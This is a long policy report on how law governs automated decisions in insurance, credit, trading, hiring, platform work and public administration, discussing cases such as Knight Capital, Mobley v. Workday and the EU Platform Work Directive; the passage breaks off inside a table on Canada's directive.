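The patients in the UnitedHealth case had Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run for the federal government. Federal law overrides most state regulation of these plans, so California's law would not have protected the patients even if they had lived there. Medicare's rules require an insurer to consider the individual patient's circumstances, and a physician or other appropriate professional must review a refusal on grounds of medical necessity. Medicare officials confirmed in February 2024 guidance that an insurer may use an algorithm to help make a decision but cannot end care on its prediction alone.

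State insurance laws also generally do not apply to employers that pay their workers' medical bills themselves, often with a company such as Cigna handling the claims. A 1974 federal law, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), overrides state rules for these plans, which cover roughly two thirds of Americans with employer health insurance. A California worker with a Cigna card may therefore have no rights under SB 1120.

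Federal rules give these workers a right to appeal. If the refusal involved a medical judgement, the plan must consult a suitably trained health professional who did not take part in the original decision, but only once the patient appeals. ProPublica reported that Cigna expected about 5% of patients to appeal a PXDX refusal.

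## Credit, banking and trading

Several American states require a clinician to make any decision by a health insurer to refuse coverage, but an American bank can let software refuse a loan on its own. Bank supervisors mostly examine the model, and consumer law requires the bank to explain each refusal. Share-trading software acts far too fast for a person to review its decisions, so regulators rely on automatic limits.

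### How a bank checks a model

American regulators call the checking of models "model risk management". The Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, set out the current principles in the *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued on 17 April 2026.

The bank starts with an inventory of the models it uses or is developing. The list should let managers judge the models' combined risk as well as the risk of each one, because several models may rely on the same data and fail together. Before a model's first use, experts validate it by examining its design, assumptions and data. They need enough independence to be objective and enough standing in the bank to get the model changed. A bank that buys a model must still assess how well it works, even if the seller keeps the code secret.

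The bank then compares the model's predictions with what happened, which the regulators call outcomes analysis. Suppose a credit model predicts that 4% of the 2,000 borrowers in one score band, or 80 people, will default. If 90 default, the model may well be sound, since chance alone would produce at least that many defaults about one time in seven. If 110 default, the bank should adjust or rebuild the model, since at least that many would default less than one time in 1,000 if the model were correct.

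This is close to the narrow test behind Aziz Huq's right to a well-calibrated machine decision, and banks have the records to run it. But the test leaves out everyone the bank refused, including the customer with the missing credit limit.

A bank could fill the gap by lending to a random sample of applicants just below its cut-off. If it approved 500 people with a predicted default rate of 15% and only 40 defaulted instead of 75, the cut-off would be too strict. But if the prediction were right and each default cost £3,000, the experiment would cost £225,000 before counting the interest from those who repaid. The guidance gives a bank little reason to spend that money, because the harms it lists are financial losses, errors in financial statements and poor management decisions, not the loss to a refused applicant.

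### The revision of April 2026

The new text replaced guidance that the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued in 2011 and the FDIC adopted in 2017. The OCC bulletin announcing the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also rescinded the OCC's handbook on models, a 2021 statement on models that detect money laundering, and a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models.

The agencies now expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also be relevant to smaller banks that depend heavily on complex models. The old threshold was $1 billion, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The definition of a model is also narrower, and excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. It would therefore exclude software that rejected everyone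 below a set income, and a calculation like Robodebt's division by 26.

Orrick also notes that the old text dealt in detail with keeping validators separate from developers, including their reporting lines and pay. The new text gives more weight to the rigour of the review than to the reporting structure. It also drops the discussion of override analysis, which examines how often staff depart from a model and with what results, though a bank can still do this analysis.

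Banks had complained that examiners applied the 2011 guidance as a set of rules, especially to small banks. The new text is explicitly unenforceable, and banks will not face supervisory criticism for ignoring it. This follows from regulations the agencies adopted in 2021, under which guidance lacks the force of law. Examiners can still act against violations of law or unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor control of models. If a large bank never validated its main credit model, an examiner would have to show that this endangered the bank, and could not simply cite the missing validation.

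### Generative and agentic AI

A footnote excludes generative AI and AI agents from the principles because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The principles therefore cover a traditional credit score at a large bank, but not an agent that reads the same application and decides on it. The bank's general risk management is supposed to cover the agent.

In a speech on 1 May, Vice Chair Michelle Bowman said that supervisors had stretched the old guidance over time, and asked which parts of model risk management should apply to AI (Federal Reserve, 2026). The agencies had promised a formal request for information on the subject. Such a request gathers comments and does not impose rules (The Daily Record, 2026). The OCC reported that banks may consider using generative and agentic AI more widely for "material financial decisions", according to Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance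 Is on the Horizon* (2026).

State regulators supervise about 79% of American banks. In September, their umbrella group published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners inspecting AI, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). By October, federal regulators were asking banks what limits they put on AI agents, whether they could trace an agent's decisions and how they would shut one down, but were still gathering information rather than prescribing answers (Khaleej Times, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say*, 2026).

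In November the OCC (2026) published a framework for its examiners, which uses the administration's term "Super Intelligence" for AI. The OCC prepared the framework with the help of AI, and a person then reviewed and approved it. Its main principle is that controls could grow with the consequences of failure, however sophisticated the software is. A simple program that can send payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

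Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026) describes four illustrative risk tiers, none with fixed controls. The OCC wants human review to be substantive and recognises that a reviewer with too many approvals or too little time to intervene may not provide it. The safeguards it lists for agents are narrow permissions, limits on the number of actions they can take, automatic stops, kill switches and procedures for putting things right with customers.

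None of this binds a bank. Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026) calls the language largely permissive, full of things a bank "may" document or "could" consider. One suggestion, that a bank define what an agent may do in testable terms, could make a practical difference. An examiner can check whether an agent waived a fee it was not allowed to waive, but not whether it "assisted customers appropriately".

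### A refused phone contract

A good model can still be wrong about one person, who needs enough information to challenge the mistake. A mobile phone operator refused an Austrian woman, called CK in the court papers, a contract costing €10 a month because the credit company Dun & Bradstreet Austria had used an automated assessment that rated her as not creditworthy.

CK went to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of its assessment. The company objected that this was a trade secret. It had told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", and the score it disclosed showed very good credit standing. In October 2019 a court found that the company had broken the GDPR. CK then asked the city of Vienna to enforce the ruling. The city refused, although the company had given her no further information,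 so she sued again.

The second court appointed an expert, who thought CK should receive her data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data were given the same value. The expert thought the company should also supply other people's scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation. The court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union whether the GDPR required this much disclosure.

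More than five years after CK had won, the CJEU held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that a person subject to a solely automated decision has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company actually applied to her data. The explanation must be concise and in plain language, so a formula or a description of every step of the calculation is not enough. The Austrian court could accept an account of how far different data would have changed the result. Dun & Bradstreet also had to explain why the assessment behind the refusal contradicted the one it had shown CK.

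An explanation of this kind would help the customer with the missing credit limit. If the bank told her that it would have approved her if she had been using 18% of her credit instead of 90%, she would see the mistake at once, because 18% is the true figure. Seeing the formula would probably not have helped her, since it was correct and only the number fed into it was wrong.

The Court also ruled that a company that thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. It held that Austria's rule that a trade secret normally defeated the request was incompatible with the GDPR. The authority or court can check the company's account against the real calculation, which CK could not do herself. This depends on the authority having staff who understand scoring models,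 and on applicants pursuing a case for years, as CK did over a €10 contract.

### Enforcement in Austria and Hamburg

In October 2023 another Austrian consumer applied online for electricity from the supplier Unsere Wasserkraft. According to PPC Land's *Austrian authority rules credit scoring fully automated decisions unlawful*, the consumer applied at 13:25, received a welcome message at 13:29, and was refused for insufficient creditworthiness at 13:30. KSV1870, an Austrian credit agency, supplied the score. The privacy group noyb took up the case, and in September 2025 Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), ruled against both companies.

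Datenschutz-Notizen explains that the authority applied the SCHUFA judgment and treated KSV1870's score as itself an automated decision. KSV1870 had no contract with the consumer, no legal authorisation for the decision and no consent, so none of the exceptions in Article 22 applied. The authority barred KSV1870 from scoring this consumer for automated decisions unless the consumer agrees.

The authority accepted that the electricity supplier's automatic refusal was necessary for entering into a contract, and reprimanded the supplier only for explaining too little. The refusal was therefore lawful for the supplier but unlawful for KSV1870, which had provided the score. The order protects only one person, although KSV1870 would presumably have no exception for anyone else in the same position.

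The Hamburg data protection authority (HmbBfDI) fined a financial company €492,000, nearly two thirds of its interim total of fines for the year. According to HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), the company had automatically rejected several customers' credit card applications although their credit was good, and answered with standard phrases when they asked why. Datenschutz-Notizen attributes the fine to the poor explanations. The authority did not need to show that the refusals themselves were wrong, which would have been much harder.

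### Reasons for refusal in the United States

Since the 1970s, American law has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender normally has 30 days to notify an applicant of a refusal. It must state the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she did not reach the required score is too vague.

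The official commentary to Regulation B describes ways to find the reasons behind a score. One way is for the lender to average the points for each factor among applicants who only just qualified, then see where the refused applicant fell furthest behind. Suppose those applicants average 55 points for using little of their available credit and 40 for the length of their credit history, and the refused applicant has 15 and 35. She is 40 points behind on the first factor and 5 on the second, so the main reason is that her balances are too high relative to her limits. The customer with the missing limit could recognise that reason as false.

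Machine-learning models often have no such points to compare, so lenders estimate how much each piece of data contributed to the decision. Two reasonable methods can produce different main reasons for the same person. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator of consumer finance, said in 2022 that a model's complexity does not excuse a lender from giving accurate reasons. In 2023 it added that a lender may not simply pick the nearest item on a sample form.

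The duty to give reasons is in the statute, so regulators cannot withdraw it by changing their guidance. The bureau's November 2025 proposal to narrow Regulation B dealt with other parts of it, including unintentional discrimination. Greenberg Traurig reports that the OCC's November 2026 framework treats banks' legal obligations as unchanged by AI.

The American duty applies whether a person or a machine refused the loan, so a lender can't avoid it by adding a clerk who confirms every score, as it might avoid Article 22. But this law gives the applicant no right to a human review or to have the decision reopened. If a credit bureau supplied the data, a separate law lets her see her file and dispute errors in it, but she usually has to apply again after the bureau corrects them.

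### Limits that work at machine speed

Trading firms send orders in fractions of a second, too fast for a person to approve each one. Regulators allow this speed but require automated checks that keep up with it. Rule 15c3-5, which the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, requires a broker with access to an exchange to use software that tests each order before sending it. The software must reject orders that would take the customer or the broker past a preset financial limit, and orders that appear to be errors because of their price or size or because they duplicate others. The broker, not its customers, must control these checks.

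The European Union has had more detailed rules since January 2018. A firm that trades by algorithm must cap the price, value and volume of its orders and the number of messages it sends. After a set number of repeated executions, the trading system must shut down until a designated member of staff turns it back on. The firm's monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event, and it must have a kill function that can immediately cancel all its unexecuted orders.

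Exchanges can also halt trading for everyone. If the S&P 500 index of large American companies falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading in all shares normally pauses for 15 minutes. It pauses again at 13% and ends for the day at 20%. Exchanges halted trading this way four times in March 2020, early in the pandemic. Separate price bands can pause trading in a single share.

A badly designed trading halt can worsen a market fall. China introduced one in January 2016 that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. It closed the market twice in the first week, and the authorities then suspended it. One common explanation is that investors rushed to sell before the halt could stop them.

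### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight Capital, one of the largest brokers in American shares, wrote new code to take part in a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders that was due to start on 1 August 2012. The code reused a signal that had once switched on an old function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter the function used to detect when an order was complete, and did not test the function again. In the days before the launch, a technician copied the new code to seven of eight servers, and nobody checked the eighth.

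At 8:01 a.m., an internal system at Knight began emailing staff about an error, "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the market opened. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the signal started Power Peg, which kept sending orders to the market because it no longer checked whether it had bought or sold enough. Knight's staff saw that something was wrong but could not find the source. While trying to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. The signal then started Power Peg on those servers too, sending even more excess orders to the market.

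Knight stopped the system after about 45 minutes. By then it had made more than four million trades in 154 stocks while trying to fill 212 customer orders. This left Knight with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and short positions of about $3.15 billion. Getting out of these positions cost more than $460 million. Investors rescued the company within days with $400 million, and a competitor merged with it the next year. In 2013 the SEC fined Knight $12 million in the agency's first case under Rule 15c3-5.

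The rule was therefore already in force, and Knight had even set a suitable limit of $2 million for the account where the unwanted shares collected. But it had not connected the limit to the software that sent the orders. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a working limit would have stopped the software within about a second. If Knight had lost the same proportion on $2 million of shares, the loss would have been about $140,000.

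The staff's attempted repair is also a reason to stop a system before diagnosing it. They were competent but had no adequate procedure for such an incident, so they had to guess while the losses mounted. Using a kill switch requires much less of staff. It would not have undone the trades already made, though, and somebody would still have had to sell the shares.

### Why limits suit credit less well

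Unlike most automated decisions, trading lets a firm add up its positions continuously and in money. The firm also bears most of its own losses, so it has a strong reason to set the limits properly. Other investors can still lose money. In 75 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than a fifth of the volume and contributed to price moves of over 5%, and some people bought or sold at those prices. But sending no more orders is a reasonable safe state, and the market can carry on without one broker.

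A wrongful loan refusal produces no such running total. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 applications a day and normally refuses 4,000. Chance alone moves that number up or down by about 50 on a typical day. If a faulty update pushed refusals to 5,000, an automatic stop would catch it within hours. If the model wrongly refused 50 people a day because of missing credit limits, the daily count would look normal. Over a month, the extra 1,500 refusals would stand out if the mix of applicants stayed the same, but a change in the mix could produce the same increase.

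Stopping the software would not get wrongly refused applicants their loans, because the bank would still need to reopen their cases. The OCC's list for AI agents includes both kill switches and procedures for putting things right with customers. The switch is needed first when a payment agent sends money to the wrong accounts.

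## Hiring and managing workers

Some American states let health insurers use software to approve coverage but require a person to make every denial. The same rule would not work for hiring, because filling a job means turning other applicants down. Rules on hiring therefore rely on testing the software or on letting rejected applicants ask for a review. After hiring, software may also assign tasks, rate people's work and close their accounts. EU law now requires a person to make the decision to close the account of someone who works through an app.

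### A job application, step by step

The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, talked to more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 and published what it learned in *Recruitment rewired*. Its *Key findings* chapter describes a company that receives around 10,000 applications a year for 100 apprentice and graduate jobs.

At some employers, an applicant first answers yes-or-no questions, which recruiters call "kill questions", such as whether she may legally work in Britain, and the wrong answer ends her application. If she passes, she takes an assessment designed to measure personality traits that the company wants. Other employers use software to score CVs, written answers, games or interview transcripts. A high score may lead to an interview. The ICO's *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) explains that a score below a set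 threshold may mean rejection before a recruiter can look at the application.

The evidence the regulator saw suggested that the employers' software did more than support decisions. Most of the employers believed otherwise, because a manager looked at the scores and chose who went forward. In a case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, software marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone, but reads the green candidates, looks at some of the amber ones and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as solely automated decisions, although the manager gave the green candidates a proper review.

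Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR require the employer to tell candidates rated red about the automated decision and let them contest it. Many employers had not set up these safeguards because they did not think they were making automated decisions. Many had also not fully checked their results for bias.

The employers volunteered to talk to the ICO, so they are probably more careful than most, and the problem may be worse elsewhere. The ICO did not audit them or study what happened to applicants. It also cites a survey by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% of 1,000 British recruitment and personnel staff said they automated rejections entirely. All 16 organisations the ICO wrote to then committed to improvements, according to its *Automated decisions can streamline the hiring process* (2026).

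Reading all 10,000 applications for five minutes each would take one person 104 working days, or about one day for every job filled. Many employers could afford that. A cheaper check is for a recruiter to read a random sample of the red files without knowing their colour. If the software marks 7,000 candidates red and the recruiter finds nobody worth interviewing in a sample of 300, then by the rule of three up to 1% of the red pile, or 70 people, could still deserve an interview.

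The safeguards do not cover kill questions, which reject applicants by a fixed rule, because the ICO does not treat the result of such a rule as a decision. An applicant who misreads the question, or whose foreign qualification does not fit the form, has no right under these articles to have a person review the rejection. ITPro's *‘The claims in the suit are false’* reports that Jill Hughes, a plaintiff in the American case *Mobley v. Workday*, says some of her rejections wrongly stated that she lacked a job's minimum requirements.

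### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring and promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year, but the law does not require anyone to read an application. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

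The auditor works out the selection rate of each group, meaning the share of its applicants that the tool puts forward, and then the impact ratio:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the highest selection rate of any group.

If the tool selects 40 of 100 men and 24 of 100 women, the selection rates are 0.40 and 0.24, and the impact ratio for women is 0.24 ÷ 0.40 = 0.6. A tool that treated men and women alike would produce a gap this large by chance in only about 2 of 100 audits. With ten applicants in each group, selecting four men and two women gives a lower ratio, 0.5, but chance could easily explain it.

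Federal guidelines from 1978 generally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the tool, though rejected applicants may cite the figure in a lawsuit.

When a tool gives scores instead of a yes or no, the city's rules require a count of the people in each group who score above the median. This can hide most of a disparity, because employers usually select from much higher up the ranking. Suppose 5,000 men and 5,000 women apply, their scores follow bell curves of equal width, and the women's average is a quarter of a standard deviation lower. About 2,750 men and 2,250 women score above the median, a ratio of 0.82. If the employer interviews the top 500, about 313 are men and 187 are women, a ratio of 0.60.

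The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool chooses good workers. A lottery would score close to 1. And the audit covers sex, race and ethnicity but not age or disability, so a tool could reject most people over 50 without the audit showing it.

Few employers have published audits. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues report that 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The missing reports don't prove that the other employers broke the law, because the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Employers judge for themselves whether they use a tool in any of these ways. An employer who believes that a manager really decides will publish nothing, and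 the British findings suggest that this belief is often wrong.

The city has done little to check compliance. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that city officials had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), but they do little to deter violations if officials do not look for them.

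### California's two sets of rules

From January 2027, California's privacy rules on automated decisions will cover hiring, allocation of work, pay, promotion and dismissal. The rules exempt businesses whose staff properly review the software's output. Other employers must give notice before using the software and explain the decision to anyone who asks. They must generally also offer an opt-out or an appeal.

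When hiring, however, an employer need not offer either if it uses the tool only to assess whether applicants can do the job, and the tool works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. A similar exemption covers the allocation of work and pay, but not dismissal. California thus accepts a sound tool in place of human review in hiring. But the employer does not have to publish a test of the tool, so a rejected applicant has to take the employer's word that it is sound.

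The state's civil rights rules, in force since October 2025, apply whether or not a person makes the final choice. They make clear that discrimination law covers automated hiring tools, and they require employers to keep the related records for four years. If an applicant sues, the court may consider whether the employer tested for bias and how well. This gives employers a reason to test before anyone complains, although the results could also be used as evidence against them.

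### Mobley v. Workday: is the vendor liable?

Workday sells personnel software to more than 11,500 organisations. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and was rejected every time. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, writes that the rejections often came within minutes and frequently before anyone at the employer had opened the file. In February 2023 Mobley sued Workday instead of the employers.

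American discrimination law covers employers, employment agencies and employers' agents. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed part of *Mobley v. Workday* (2024) to continue. She held that Workday was not an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But it could plausibly be an agent, because its customers had allegedly delegated to it the traditional job of rejecting and advancing applicants (Akin Gump, *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, 2026). She dismissed the claim that Workday discriminated intentionally, leaving mostly the claim that its tools had an unequal effect.

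If the agent theory succeeds, a rejected applicant could sue one company for a fault that affected hundreds of employers. That would help with the responsibility gap that troubled the court in OQ's credit case. Liability would also extend across state borders. In June 2026 Lin let claims under California law proceed because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools there. ASE, an American employers' association, objects that a California vendor could then be liable for hiring across the country, even where the employer is not subject to California law. According to HR Dive, the same ruling revived a disability claim by an applicant with asthma and a history of cancer, who alleges that the software screened for patterns linked to medical leave and treatment.

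More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim against Workday. On 10 November 2026 the company asked the judge to break up that group and to refuse class actions on race, sex, age and disability. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). Each customer chooses whether to turn on the disputed features, such as one that compares a CV with a job posting, and Workday says recruiters decide whom to reject.

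Workday also points out that the applicants report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. That comparison is weaker than it looks because most job applications fail, so lists of rejections would look alike even if the software considerably reduced older people's chances. A more useful test would compare the rejection rates of older and younger applicants with the features on and off. According to Workday, the applicants' expert did not analyse age because the data the company handed over did not include it.

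The applicants cannot use Workday's own tests either. In May a magistrate judge refused to make the company hand over its bias-testing data, finding it privileged because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*). A company can therefore test thoroughly and keep the results secret, so a law that relies on testing has to specify who sees them.

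Judge Lin will hear both sides on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's tools discriminated or whether Workday was in fact an agent. Employers can still face discrimination claims, and Mills reports that since 1 October Connecticut has barred them from using AI as a defence to such claims.

### How an app manages a courier

A delivery courier may never have a human manager. The app offers her shifts or orders, tracks her location, records which offers she refuses and collects customer ratings. It may use this information to decide what to offer her next.

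Deliveroo's Italian system, called Frank, ranked couriers to decide how early they could book shifts. Bookings for the following week opened on Mondays. The highest-ranked couriers could book from 11 a.m., and the others had to wait until 3 p.m. or 5 p.m., when fewer good shifts were left. A courier's rank fell if she missed shifts she had booked or cancelled them less than 24 hours ahead, and rose if she worked at busy weekend times. In December 2020 a court in Bologna found this discriminatory, because couriers lost rank for missing or cancelling shifts whatever the reason, including illness or a strike. Deliveroo had stopped using the system a month earlier.

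Suspension cuts off a courier's income at once. In October 2022 a young courier for Glovo, another delivery company, died after a collision while making a delivery in Florence. Glovo's system then sent a message to his account saying it had been closed for breach of the company's terms. Italy's data protection authority investigated and in November 2024 fined Glovo's Italian subsidiary €5 million for a range of violations.

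Human review does not necessarily provide meaningful oversight. Uber closed several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud and told a Dutch court that its staff had reviewed the software's findings. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal concluded that the staff's role was little more than symbolic, and that Uber owed the drivers an explanation of the automated decisions.

### The Platform Work Directive

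The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, sets minimum rules that member states must put into national law. It covers companies that organise paid work through an app or website and use automated systems to monitor people or make decisions about them. It applies to systems that "take or support" decisions. A platform therefore cannot avoid most of its duties by having a person confirm the software's choice, as a bank might try to do under Article 22 of the GDPR.

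Article 5 presumes that a person is an employee if the facts show that the platform directs and controls the work, and the platform has to prove otherwise. Most of the rules on automated systems protect self-employed couriers as well.

Article 7 bars automated systems from using data on a worker's emotional or psychological state or private conversations, and from collecting any data while she is neither working nor offering to work. They also may not predict whether she will join a union or strike, infer her ethnic origin, migration status, health, religion or sexual orientation, or identify her by comparing her face or fingerprint with a database. These bans apply from the start of recruitment, even if the worker consents or there is a business reason for the processing.

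Article 9 requires the platform to tell workers what its systems monitor and decide, which main factors they use and how much each one counts. Under this rule, couriers ranked by Frank would have learned that late cancellations lowered their rank.

Article 10 requires platforms to evaluate, at least every two years, how automated decisions affect workers, including their equal treatment. Workers' representatives must take part. The staff who oversee the systems need the training and authority to override them, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. That protection would matter to reviewers like those in the Joint Research Centre's hiring experiment, where some professionals would not challenge their employer's guidelines. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination, the platform must change the system or, if necessary, stop using it.

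The same article requires a human being to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract, or any other decision that is equally harmful to the worker. It sets no minimum time for the review and doesn't specify what the reviewer must read. A person also reviewed the decisions in Uber's case. Courts will have to decide whether clicking to approve a decision is enough, though the duty to give reasons makes that harder to defend.

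Under Article 11, a worker can ask for an explanation of any automated or software-supported decision and discuss it with a contact person who has the authority to deal with it. For a suspension, a refusal to pay or a similar decision, the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. If a decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of making it, or compensate the worker if it cannot.

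The deadline for correcting a wrongful suspension can pass before the deadline for answering a request for review. If a platform suspends a courier on 1 March and she asks for a review on 10 March, it has until 24 March to answer, but it should already have corrected a wrongful suspension by 15 March. The directive doesn't require the platform to keep her account open in the meantime. In a survey of more than 1,000 food couriers in Paris and Bordeaux, cited in Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026), respondents worked an average of 63 hours a week for less than €4 an hour after expenses. A courier with those hours and earnings would lose up to about €500 in a two-week suspension.

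Article 11 also excludes some self-employed people who sell to consumers through a platform. An older EU regulation gives these sellers a right to reasons and a complaints procedure. Data protection authorities enforce Articles 7 to 11 where they concern personal data, and can impose fines as high as those under the GDPR.

### Who met the deadline

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to implement the platform work directive. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia finished in time, according to Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026). Malta and Cyprus already had laws that give platform workers employee status. 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026) reports that Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the directive. In late November, eight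 states, including Germany, had not published a draft, according to Human Rights Watch.

The delay matters because a worker generally cannot rely on a directive against a private company until her country has made it law. A courier in Berlin therefore still depends on the GDPR, whose Article 22 covers only decisions made by software alone. The European Commission can take states that miss the deadline to court, and in 2025 the Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million for its delay in implementing a directive on whistle-blowers.

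A country can meet the deadline without adopting generous rules. When Estonia drafted its law in July, ministers chose the minimum version. Bolt, the Estonian ride and delivery company, welcomed it and expected its drivers to remain independent, according to dv.ee's *Платформы довольны* (2026).

### A human decision or an audit?

It makes sense for people to make all suspension decisions, because suspensions are fairly rare and a wrong one harms the worker far more than a review burdens the platform. Suppose a platform has 10,000 couriers and suspends 200 a month. At 20 minutes a case, reviewing every suspension would take about 67 hours a month, less than half of one full-time job. The platform could still suspend someone quickly after a credible report of violence, as long as a person was available to decide.

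Allocation of work is different because a platform may make thousands of offers an hour, and nobody could approve each one. A courier can still lose about half her income without being suspended, if her daily offers fall from 20 to 10. She might argue that this was a decision of "equivalent detriment", but she would first have to notice the fall and show that the ranking caused it. The Article 9 information would help her do that, and an audit would help more.

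An audit can also reveal a pattern that no single reviewer sees. Suppose 4,000 of the 10,000 couriers were born abroad, and they receive 120 of the month's 200 suspensions. Their suspension rate is 3%, compared with 1.3% for everyone else. Someone reviewing one file at a time may find each suspension defensible and never learn that foreign-born couriers are more than twice as likely to be suspended. But if the platform evaluates suspensions only every two years, it could suspend 4,800 people between evaluations.

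As in the Dutch childcare case, limits on data about origin make this check harder. Article 7 bars the automated systems from inferring ethnic origin or migration status, so the platform needs another source of this data for its evaluation, such as a voluntary survey kept separate from the systems that rank and suspend people.

New York requires an independent audit with a public summary, while the directive has platforms do their own evaluation and share it with workers' representatives. Neither law sets a level of disparity at which a tool automatically fails. New York's law doesn't help an applicant whom an unbiased tool wrongly rejects, whereas the directive gives a suspended courier reasons and a review. Suspensions need both an audit and individual review. In hiring, with 10,000 applicants, a good audit and a review of a random sample of rejected applications would probably find more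 errors than a manager who glances at every low score.

Employers object mainly to the cost and the uncertainty. Raoul Parekh and Alison Bell of Littler, a law firm that represents employers, call the duty to consult workers' representatives about algorithms onerous and point out in *EU Platform Work Directive* that such representatives may not exist. In January 2026 Germany's Federal Labour Court held that a delivery area run purely through an app is not an establishment that can have its own works council, the elected body that normally represents German employees. Platforms without representatives may inform workers directly about new systems, but that leaves nobody to take part in the evaluation held every two years, which is a bigger problem for couriers than for the platform.

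Unions think the directive covers too few people and that governments may enforce it weakly. *The Platform Work Directive*, Wray's (2026) guide for the European Trade Union Confederation, recommends extending the directive's rules on algorithms to all workers, letting them consult a data expert whenever they use these rights, and tying fines to turnover. The case for extension is strong, because a warehouse can rank and discipline its staff with the same kind of software. Spain already requires any employer that uses algorithms in employment decisions to be open about them, according to Parekh and Bell. But the directive's rule that a person must decide on a dismissal covers only platform work, and a warehouse worker elsewhere in the EU has to rely on the GDPR and national law on unfair dismissal.

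## Public authorities: benefits, schools, police and courts

Someone refused unemployment benefits cannot turn to another unemployment office, whereas a courier who loses her account with one app can sign up with another, and an applicant refused by one bank can try a second. The state can also arrest and imprison people, which no company may do.

Public law demands more of officials than private law demands of firms. An official needs a legal power for every decision and must usually give reasons that a court can examine. Where the law leaves a choice, the official is supposed to consider each case individually instead of applying one fixed rule to everybody. Automation can lead officials to breach each of these duties. Australia's Robodebt scheme, for instance, had no lawful basis for the debts it calculated by averaging income, and in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials often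 gave parents no reasons for their decisions.

### Canada's questionnaire

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to assess how risky a system is before they use it, and the result determines the safeguards. New systems have had to follow the directive since April 2020. It covers software that decides alone and software that helps an officer decide. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that it applies even when the officer makes the final decision.

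The department starts with an online questionnaire, described in the May 2026 version of the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, such as what data the system uses, how long its effects last and whether officials can reverse them. Another 41 questions, worth up to 77 points, cover precautions such as audit trails and a way to challenge decisions. If the department earns at least 80% of the precaution points, it deducts 15% from its risk score. A final score of up to 25% of the maximum puts the system at Level I, up to 50% at Level II, up to 75% at Level III and anything higher at Level IV. The department answers the questions at the start of the design and again before launch, and must publish the final result.

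The 2023 text of the directive attaches these duties to the levels:

| Level | Who decides | What people are told | Outside review | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Software may decide alone | A published general explanation | None | None |
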